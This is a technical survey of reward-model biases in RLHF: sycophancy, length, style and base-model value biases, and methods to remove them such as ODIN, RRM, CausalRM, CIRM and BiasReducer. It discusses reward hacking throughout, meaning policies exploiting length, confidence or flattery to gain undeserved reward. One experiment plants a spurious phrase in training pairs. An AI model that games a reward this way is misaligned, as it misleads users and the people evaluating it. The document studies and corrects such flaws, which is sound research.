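"The answer is 12" agrees with a user who suggested 12 and contradicts one who suggested 15. A reward that ignored the prompt would score it the same in both cases, so it couldn't favour agreement. The sycophancy test and the second position test change only the user's message, not the candidate responses, so any change in the reward gap comes from the prompt-dependent part. The biases they test for are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that all exploitable biases are in the shared part. Flattery is a partial exception, because a reward model can detect "What a brilliant question" without access to the question, and a policy can write it in response to any prompt.

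Refusals are more complicated because whether penalising one is a mistake depends on the request. A program can recognise "I can't help with that" from the response alone, so a reward model could subtract a fixed amount from every such response, and that penalty would be part of the prompt-free reward. The penalty is right when someone asks for a soup recipe but wrong when someone asks for help with poisoning a neighbour. The reward model trained on Arena that failed most safety tests may have learned such a penalty.

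The same distinction applies to length. A fixed bonus for longer answers suits the hostel manager in the egg example but misleads the cook. Finding that a feature is visible in the response therefore does not show whether the reward model treats it the same way under every prompt, or under which prompts that treatment is wrong. The Allen Institute model's treatment of hedging did vary by prompt, reversing between mathematics and general questions.

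### What reward models memorise

A bias can also be visible in the response and still be peculiar to one dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such biases by comparing how reward models judge pairs they have seen in training with how they judge pairs they haven't. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. For each pair they calculated

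$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{preferred wins}) \mid \text{pair seen}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{preferred wins}) \mid \text{pair not seen}\big]$$

If the model gives the preferred response a 95% chance when it has seen the pair and 90% when it hasn't, *M* is 0.05, and a general rule accounts for nearly all of its success. If the chances are 95% and 40%, *M* is 0.55, and the model has largely memorised the answer.

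The data came from PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and an English subset of Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs). Language models and other programs labeled every response for 84 features, such as complexity, politeness, emotion, compliance and sycophancy. A small neural network then predicted the reward models' success on each pair from the differences in these features and from information about the users and the dataset.

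In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor was which model had written each response in a pair. The reward models were not given the names, so they must have identified the writers by style. The models they scored highly were broadly the ones people liked, so this shortcut is useful most of the time. It fails when a generally unpopular model writes the better answer. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs of that kind, and they did better after training mainly because they had memorised the exceptions.

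This shortcut can be detected from the response, so it can work under any prompt. But it doesn't recur across datasets, because it depends on which 21 models were in PRISM. It wasn't available in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the responses.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Those people didn't differ from the others in their English or their choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A reward model that has learned the habits of one recruitment wave will probably generalise badly, but it gives a policy little to exploit because the policy can't change who is asking.

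Length and compliance followed a different pattern. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured the longer or more complex response even where people had preferred the simpler one. Training on those pairs taught them the exceptions individually. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which people had preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs in which people preferred compliance, but had to memorise those in which people preferred a refusal. One would expect this if a reward model applied a simple rule to every request and memorised the requests that break it.

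Sycophancy did not show the same pattern, and the sycophancy features contributed little overall. The models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred response adopted the user's framing without question, so they hadn't learned a general rule favouring such responses. The data may explain the difference from the audit, since neither dataset was built around users who suggest wrong answers.

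Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models' confidence rose most on pairs where the user strongly preferred one response. They consider this wasted memorisation, which would be more useful on pairs where the preference was slight. In PRISM, however, training used the size of the user's preference directly, which partly explains the result.

The features explained 52% of the variation in success on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. These are associations, and five unseen runs per pair give only a rough estimate of how well a model generalises. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

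### Biases that come from the base model

A reward model inherits some of its biases from the language model it was built on, before it sees any preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model or a close relative slightly higher than the other groups did.

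Every group ranked the same responses, so differences in quality can't explain this result, though they might explain the result of the audit's style test. Differences in preference data can't fully explain it either, because the lean remained when Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on the same data. But the data did contribute, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference pairs, some of which contain Tulu's own responses, favoured Tulu more strongly.

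Base models can also pass on preferences about content. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to a question. On a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. A reward model that the same developer built on Llama, using the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

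The pattern held across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, such as "friends". The difference reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. A fixed bonus for a word would have raised its rank under both questions, so this bias depends on the prompt. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the gap between the two families went in the same direction under both questions, as it would if the bias did not depend on the prompt.

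Christian and colleagues found the same preferences for achievement and relationships in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to words. They then trained reward models on both with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With around 100,000 pairs or more, it largely disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. A gap also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

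One-word answers are very different from ordinary use, and the question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer. But the experiment shows that two developers could clean the same preference dataset perfectly and still get reward models with different values.

### Three meanings of "most"

The shared part could carry most of the bias in at least three senses. It could account for most of the variance in rewards, most of the ranking errors, or most of the reward that a policy gains in training. These three measures can give very different answers, as an invented example shows.

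Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds a small bonus for length:

$$r = q + 0.2\,\ell$$

Quality *q* and length ℓ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Length then accounts for about 4% of the variance in the reward (0.04/1.04) and reverses the order of about 6% of pairs (exactly arctan(0.2)/π). Since the model has no other flaw, length causes all of its ranking errors.

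How much each feature contributes to the gain in reward depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the language model already writes. If the features are normally distributed, each contributes to the gain in proportion to its share of the variance, so length, which explains 4% of the variance, supplies 4% of the gain. Reinforcement learning can move the policy far outside its original range. If training raises quality by 1 standard deviation and length by 10, quality adds 1 point to the reward and length adds 2, so length supplies two thirds of the gain.

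### Share of the reward's variance

The relevant variance is in the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, not in raw scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on one dataset, while human ratings of the same responses hardly differed between prompts. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt. Raw scores therefore contain a large component that all responses to a prompt share. This component can be inferred partly from the responses themselves, but it cancels out when one response's score is subtracted from another's.

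For gaps, let *d* be a pair's average gap over a set of suitable prompts and *b* the departure from that average under a particular prompt. Because *b* averages zero for each pair,

$$\operatorname{Var}(g) = \operatorname{Var}(d) + \operatorname{Var}(b), \qquad \text{prompt-free share} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

Researchers could measure this share without human judges, using a reward model and pairs of responses that make sense under several prompts, but no study appears to have reported it. The swap test by Mao and colleagues suggests the share could be large, but most of their random prompts didn't suit either response.

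The estimated effects of individual features are small. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance explained. On that basis, Fein and colleagues attribute about 1% of the variance in reward ranks to the style of a typical language model and 4% to 16% to the styles with the strongest effects. Their correlations between length and reward among responses to the same chat request imply that length explains less than 3% of the variance for every reward model, including DeBERTa. The length estimate could be too low if a model favours long answers to some requests and short answers to others, because the correlations would partly cancel in the average. It also covers only responses from one small language model.

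The named biases seem to explain little of the variance in recent reward models. The prompt-free part as a whole may explain much more, because it also includes real merits such as good grammar.

### Share of the ranking errors

RM-Bench presents the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, which gives some idea of how many of a reward model's errors come from style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports RM-Bench results for an uncorrected reward model and for one corrected only for length.

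| Style of the two answers | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 87.6 | 46.3 |
| Same style | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Incorrect answer more elaborate | 42.0 | 72.0 |

The uncorrected model gets 30% of pairs wrong when the styles match, and a preference for elaborate answers can't explain those errors. The error rate rises to 58% when the incorrect answer is more elaborate, so style accounts for roughly half of the errors on those pairs. But the same preference prevents errors when the correct answer is more elaborate, so the average error rate over the three rows is 33.5%, only 3.5 points higher than with matched styles. Style therefore accounts for about a tenth of errors when all three kinds of pairs are weighted equally. In ordinary use, its share depends on how often the better answer is the plainer one. The length correction mostly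 replaced one set of errors with another.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected Arena votes in which style conflicts with what the visitor preferred. Five reward models agreed with the visitors 20% to 51% of the time. Weakening each model's dependence on features such as length and confidence raised accuracy by an average of 18 points, removing just over a quarter of the errors. The remaining errors could come from biases the method missed or from the models misjudging content. The features it could adjust included sycophancy, which depends on the prompt, so some of the improvement may not come from the prompt-free part.

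Errors that depend on the prompt can be just as severe where they occur. In the audit, a wrong suggestion from the user overturned between 24% and 63% of correct judgments, while hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Comparing their shares of all errors would require knowing how often each situation arises in ordinary use, which none of these studies measures. Suppose users suggest a wrong answer in 5% of comparisons, and this overturns 30% of the judgments that would have been right. Wrong suggestions then cause errors in at most 1.5% of all comparisons. If a hedged correct answer competes with a plain wrong one in 20% of comparisons, and hedging lowers accuracy by 23 points, it causes errors in 4.6% of all comparisons. If the two frequencies were swapped, wrong suggestions would cause more errors than hedging.

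The strongest evidence that the shared part carries most of the exploitable biases comes from tests in which the right choice changes with the prompt. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, all of the best reward model's errors on pairs could have come from ranking the same response higher under both prompts. But the benchmark was designed to penalise this, so it can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

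### Share of the reward gained in training

Singhal and colleagues came close to measuring length bias directly. In their experiments, longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained on two datasets and about half on the third. Some of that gain was legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. The reward models also date from 2023, and newer ones treat length differently.

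The audit's best-of-N results suggest that length now matters less, at least in mathematics. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each problem, removing the length direction raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. As in the invented example, though, a bias that does little harm in best-of-N may do much more under reinforcement learning, which can push a feature to extremes.

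Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can be good at choosing among existing responses but much less useful for training a policy. They used 17 reward models to train a Tulu policy that began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. One reward model built on Llama was among the best at choosing from 16 responses, yet training against it raised the policy's score only to 54.5. A reward model built on Tulu was worse at choosing responses but raised the score to 60.4. Reward models built on Tulu but trained on a different collection of prompts raised it to 57.0 and 58.5. How much a policy really improves as its reward rises thus depends on how well the reward model matches the policy and the prompts. We can't tell from these scores whether the badly matched policies exploited length, a familiar style or errors specific to certain requests.

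Policies seem to exploit both the shared and the task-specific parts. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a reward model before and after reducing its dependence on selected features. Policies trained against the edited version gave less verbose and less sycophantic answers, at about the same quality according to Claude Sonnet 5. Unlike verbosity, agreement with the user can't be judged from the response alone. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the reward came from each.

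Researchers could measure the prompt-free share of a policy's gain in score by taking its responses to the same prompts before and after training and scoring both sets under other suitable prompts. If the newer response leads by 3 points under its own prompt and by an average of 2 under the others, two thirds of the gain is prompt-free. Some of those 2 points may reflect a better answer, so people would then have to judge the same responses under the same prompts.

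## Can the prompt-free part be removed from a reward model?

Removing the whole prompt-free part would damage a reward model even if researchers could measure that part perfectly. Suppose two texts differ only in grammar, and a reward model scores the grammatical one 3 points higher in a bug report and 1 point higher in a chat between friends. If the two requests are equally common, the rule proposed by Mao and colleagues gives a prompt-free gap of 2. Subtracting 2 leaves the grammatical text 1 point ahead in the bug report but 1 point behind in the chat, so the model would reward bad grammar in the chat even though nobody prefers it.

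Developers therefore try to remove only the harmful portion, and every method needs an assumption to identify it. The simplest is that developers already know which feature causes the harm.

### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, treated length as the known culprit. They gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, that read the same hidden state. One produces a quality score *r*_Q and the other a length score *r*_L. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the human labels and also minimises

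$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

where ℓ is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. This term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it perfectly. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality score as the reward.

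On OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, the correlation between quality score and length was only −0.03. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people preferred the longer response, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one.

People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the corrected model still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%, so it favoured length more often than people did. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it can be near zero even when the model tends to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

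In a small human study, eight college students preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers of similar average length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

### Borrowing answers to other questions

Developers can't list every harmful feature in advance. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, instead assume that harmful features are those that would sway a judge whatever the prompt. They represent a preference label *C* with this causal graph:

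$$(X, Y_1, Y_2) \to S \to C, \qquad (Y_1, Y_2) \to A \overset{?}{\to} C$$

*X* is the prompt and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the responses. *S* measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. *A* stands for artifacts, such as length or bold text, that depend on the responses alone. The aim is to train a reward model without the arrow from *A* to *C*.

Ordinary preference pairs may not show whether that arrow exists. If the response that suits the prompt is also the longer one in every pair, *S* and *A* explain the labels equally well. RRM is meant to separate them by adding four responses, borrowed from two randomly chosen examples, to each prompt's original two. These six responses form 15 pairs, including the original. In the 14 new pairs, a response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses tie.

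Suppose the prompt asks how to boil eggs and the borrowed responses concern mortgages and goldfish. In all three examples, people preferred a response with bold text to a plain one.

| Pair, judged as answers about eggs | Number of pairs | Result for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer against plain egg answer | 1 | Wins |
| Bold egg answer against plain borrowed answer | 2 | Wins |
| Plain egg answer against bold borrowed answer | 2 | Loses |
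| Bold borrowed answer against plain borrowed answer | 4 | Ties |
| Two bold or two plain answers | 6 | No difference in bold text |

Bold text won in every original pair. Among the nine pairs that now differ in bold text, it wins three, loses two and ties four. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 56%, so a model that relies only on bold text does little better than guessing.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that the added pairs eliminate the arrow from *A* to *C*. But a reward model could still fit all 15 labels with a more complicated shortcut, in which it scores on-topic answers higher and gives only those answers a bonus for bold text. The new pairs never contradict this rule, because none of them contains two on-topic answers. The method therefore makes the simplest shortcut less useful but doesn't rule out the one that matters when a policy's answers are all on topic.

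The method still worked fairly well in practice. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained reward models based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 700,000 preference pairs from RLHFlow. To limit computation, they kept only the added pairs that the ordinary model got clearly wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on the harder chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

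They also used an ordinary reward model, ODIN and RRM to choose the pairs for training policies with DPO. The table shows the policies' results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1 | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1 | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3 | 52.5 | 1,723 |

ODIN and RRM both shortened the answers and raised the length-corrected win rate, but only RRM raised the uncorrected one. ODIN may have removed some useful detail along with the padding. The automatic judge may also favor longer answers regardless of quality, in which case the uncorrected figures exaggerate that loss.

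RRM's labelling rule has a weakness with harmful requests because it ranks even a rejected response to a prompt above one borrowed from another prompt. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour, and the rejected response gives instructions. A borrowed refusal, such as "I can't help with that", would be a much better answer, but the rule labels the instructions as the winner.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add generated answers that differ in qualities that should affect the reward, so that training strengthens the model's response to those qualities as well as weakening its response to artifacts.

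### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a good answer contains enough information to reconstruct what the user asked. It assumes that a response's embedding is the sum of the prompt's intent and unrelated artifacts. If several people answer the same question, the intent should be common to all their answers, while the artifacts vary and average out.

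They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from a sparse representation of each response. The decoder's squared error, *s(x, y)*, is low when the response points clearly back to its prompt. The loss for training the reward model then becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r + k\,\Delta s\big)$$

where Δ means the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, and *k* sets the strength of the signal. Because training fits *r + ks* to the labels that *r* alone would ordinarily fit, the new reward is in effect

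$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k\,s(x,y)$$

The method subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that are hard to trace back to their prompts. If the ordinary reward gap is 1 and the preferred response's penalty is half a point smaller than the rejected response's, the new gap is 1.5.

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite 300 preferred responses to be longer or more sycophantic. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it picked the preferred response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder adds something human labels don't contain. It also means the decoder can't distinguish better answers from worse ones on its own, so it can help only by discouraging padding and digressions.

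Next, they trained reward models on 70,000 pairs from RLHFlow, again starting from Gemma 2. They also trained a version of RRM on the same data, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between methods. The table shows RewardBench accuracy (%) for the nine-billion-parameter models.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | With decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4 | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Harder chat | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
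| Safety | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 82.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| All pairs | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

The decoder leads RRM by less than a point overall, and RRM scored higher with two-billion-parameter models, 75.5% to 74.5%. The comparison also required changes to RRM, because its original model could output ties, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't do.

RRM lost accuracy on reasoning and gained on safety in the original experiment, but here it gained on reasoning and lost nearly 9 points on safety. The flawed labels for harmful requests may have contributed, though the changes to the method could also be responsible. The decoder has a similar problem, because a refusal may contain little information about the request. Lu and colleagues switched off the signal for about 7% of training pairs in which the preferred response had a much higher error than the rejected one, but safety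 accuracy still fell slightly.

They then tested the reward models on three rewrites of helpful responses: a longer version, a shortened form of that version with the same content, and a long version that drifted off topic. The ordinary reward model scored one length above the other in about three quarters of pairs, while the model trained with the decoder was almost evenly split (48%). The decoder-trained model also scored the long on-topic version above the long off-topic one 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

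In best-of-8 selection, however, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%. The gain may be small partly because a competent model's answers are rarely off topic. The decoder also can't help with the egg example, since you can't tell from either text whether a cook or a hostel manager asked for it.

### Separating factors with an adversary

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., ICML 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that aims to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. It compresses the hidden state *h* into two sets of numbers, *z*_c and *z*_nc. The reward depends only on *z*_c, the causal factors, and *z*_nc should hold whatever is irrelevant to the reward.

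A second head, called the adversary, tries to predict the human label from *z*_nc. During training, the encoder that produces the two sets receives the adversary's learning signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the adversary fail. A decoder also has to rebuild *h* from both sets, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. Leaving out the weights on each term, the encoder minimises

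$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(z_c) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}(z_{nc}) + \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + K(z_c) + K(z_{nc})$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state and the *K* terms limit how much information each set can carry.

This objective sorts features by whether they predict the labels, not by whether they make an answer better. If annotators favoured long answers, length predicts the labels. The adversary then pushes length out of *z*_nc, and because *h* must still be rebuilt, the encoder tends to put length in *z*_c, where it can affect the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can identify the true causal factors, but the proof assumes data from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and the training objective doesn't use such environments.

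The experiments are more encouraging than this objection suggests. In one, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the HH-RLHF training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to preferred and rejected responses equally often. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, only 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data.

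Much of this protection seems to come from limiting information. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the hidden state without splitting it, reached 66.8% accuracy, about two thirds of the way from the ordinary model to CausalRM. When Yang and colleagues removed both information limits from CausalRM, its accuracy fell to 46.0%. They also tested a version of ODIN that targeted the phrase directly, which reached 66.7%.

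On mathematics, they grouped preferred solutions by length and compared the average normalised reward in each group. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM was also the most accurate, at 70.1%, compared with 68.8% for ODIN and 67.9% for the ordinary model. But on the harder MATH problems it scored 58.4%, slightly below the ordinary model's 60.2%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a debiased model still responds to changes that matter. They replaced the final answer in correct math solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, the ordinary model in 65%, and InfoRM in 29%. This suggests that a reward model can become less sensitive to some spurious features without becoming insensitive in general, although a wrong final answer in math is much easier to define than a weak paragraph in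 an essay.

### Corrections after training

All these methods require training a reward model. Other researchers alter a reward model that is already trained, as in the audit that removed single directions from the hidden state.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for individual neurons whose activity correlates with a suspected bias. Their method, CIRM, covers length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words a response has in common with the prompt. They measure each feature on 500 RewardBench examples and find the neurons most strongly correlated with it. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values, so their activity is the same for both responses in a pair.

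This assumes that the chosen neurons carry the bias and little else. CIRM altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, but fewer than 0.1% in the larger FsfairX. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both.

BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues that improved agreement with Arena visitors, edits only the final layer. It trains an encoder to recognise seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji or exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each feature, it finds the direction in which the hidden state tends to move as the feature increases. It then removes some of that direction from the final layer's weights, which affects the score in the same way as the audit's correction to the hidden state. It removes the amount that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on separate preference data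 by more than a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much the edits would change the scores, then combines the edits for up to four features. This doesn't require preference labels for the new dataset.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five reward models, with RRM adapted to fine-tune the same models. JudgeBiasBench tests whether superficial changes to a response can mislead a judge.

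| Test | Original | RRM fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, worse answer more elaborate | 52.5 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer performed best on average, but RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. On the Arena votes, the single edit that had worked best on the training data raised accuracy by 10.1 points when applied everywhere, while choosing one edit for each dataset raised it by 15.7. The most damaging bias evidently varies between datasets and reward models, so developers can't keep reusing one correction.

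No study has compared all six main methods. In most direct comparisons, the newest method wins, but its developers ran the test. RRM beat ODIN on AlpacaEval 2, CausalRM beat ODIN on mathematics, and BiasReducer beat RRM on pairs where style misleads. Mao and colleagues beat RRM by choosing training pairs with a small prompt-free gap. These comparisons use different data and base models, so they don't establish a single ranking.

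### When the user wanted the longer answer

A test that contains only pairs where style favors the wrong response can't show whether a correction causes errors on other pairs. In every pair of the Arena test above, the visitor preferred the shorter response, though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A program that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. BiasReducer's 50.8% shows that it removed much of the pull towards longer answers, but not how accurate it is when visitors prefer the longer answer.

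Shinoda and colleagues show the downside more clearly because they report both sides of RM-Bench. They compared CIRM with a linear length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character, and with locally weighted regression. The regression estimates how the reward usually varies with length and subtracts that estimate. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Correction | GRM, better answer more elaborate | GRM, better answer plainer | FsfairX, better answer more elaborate | FsfairX, better answer plainer |
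|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Linear length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

Local regression nearly balanced the two columns for GRM. It overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate when the good answer was plain. FsfairX's average accuracy on RM-Bench, including pairs with matching styles, stayed at 71.3%, so this length correction also mostly replaced one set of errors with another.

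Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as avoiding this trade-off, and it does, mainly because it changed so little. On FsfairX it slightly reduced accuracy where the better answer was the plainer one, whereas a debiasing method should raise accuracy there. The linear penalty helped more on FsfairX, raising average accuracy from 71.3% to 73.0%.

Similar losses can appear in policies. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label data for training a Llama policy. Adding the linear penalty raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. CIRM raised both, to 41.9% and 50.1%. But with a Gemma policy, CIRM had almost no effect on either win rate.

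Accuracy therefore falls in many cases where the better answer is longer or more formatted, and it tends to fall further with stronger corrections. But these benchmarks sort pairs by the style of the better answer, not by what the user asked for. An elaborate answer can be better because it contains a necessary explanation, even if the user didn't ask for headings. A direct test would use prompts that call for a detailed guide or a one-line reply, and report the corrected model's accuracy on each type separately. Zhou and Li's benchmark uses prompts of this kind for conciseness and other styles.

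### A linear penalty in current practice

Some developers still use the simplest correction. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe a training recipe that a team at Amazon published in September 2026. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and ends with RLHF using an open reward model and a linear length penalty. In general form, such a penalty changes the reward gap to

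$$g'(x) = g(x) - \alpha(\ell_1 - \ell_2)$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lengths of the two responses and α is the price per unit of length. For a given pair, the change is the same under every prompt. The penalty therefore shifts only the prompt-free gap and leaves the prompt-dependent part exactly as it was.

Whether that helps depends on what the reward model has learned. In the egg example, the long text should be 2 points ahead for the hostel manager and 2 points behind for the cook. Suppose a reward model accounts for the request correctly but adds an undeserved 3 points for length, putting the long text 5 points ahead for the manager and 1 point ahead for the cook. A 3-point length penalty corrects both gaps. Suppose instead that a model's scores don't depend on the request, and the long text is 0.8 points ahead for every prompt. The same penalty puts the short text ahead for every prompt,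 which is wrong for the three quarters of prompts that resemble the manager's.

The final stage of the Rufus-Air recipe raised the win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, an automated comparison of chat answers, from 83.1% to 89.1%. On creative writing, where users may well want long answers, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of the official GLM-4.5-Air. These results reflect the whole stage, so they don't show what the penalty contributed or whether it discouraged longer stories.

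Chang and colleagues also limit how long the model trains against a reward it could exploit. They train it on mathematics and coding early, because programs can check the results. They leave RLHF until last because they consider its reward for open-ended answers the most vulnerable.

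## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

A length penalty keeps a policy from earning undeserved reward with long responses, but the policy may then rely more on another feature, such as sounding confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that this is a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. Surface features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and often with quality too. A correction that looks successful on a fixed set of test responses can therefore have different effects on the responses a policy learns to write.

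### Removing one feature from a reward

To measure how much a reward depends on each feature, Lamparth and colleagues use linear regression. If Φ is the list of feature values for a response, the coefficients that best predict the reward *r* on the test responses are

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

Each coefficient is the reward's linear reliance on one feature, meaning how much the reward changes with that feature when the others on the list stay the same. To remove feature *i*, the correction subtracts its contribution:

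$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the same test responses, the new reward has zero reliance on feature *i* and unchanged reliance on the others.

Suppose length and confidence both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedges take up words. The average product of the reward with length is 1.5, and with confidence it is 0. Then

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

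The reward rises by 2 points for each standard deviation of length and by 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence. Its correlation with confidence is still zero, because confident answers tend to be shorter, and the points they lose for length cancel the points they gain for confidence. The correction subtracts 2 points per standard deviation of length, which leaves a reliance of 0 on length and 1 on confidence.

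Now suppose a policy starts out writing responses with this same distribution, and training finds the best balance between reward and the drift penalty, with β = 1. If the features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, their averages move by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = g_{\text{length}} + \rho\, g_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = g_{\text{conf}} + \rho\, g_{\text{length}}$$

With the original reward, length rises by 1.5 and confidence doesn't change. With the corrected reward, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. The reward model already gave higher scores to confident answers, but it rewarded length more strongly, and because long answers tend to be hedged, the two effects on confidence cancelled out.

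If the correlation were +0.5, confidence would rise by 2 with the original reward and by only 1 with the corrected one. In this simple model, removing a preference for length makes a policy more confident only if longer answers tend to be less confident. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in the average of another spurious feature, even a fall, as redirection, so their definition is broader than one bias growing in place of another.

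### The possible outcomes

They classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward.

| Quality of the responses | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
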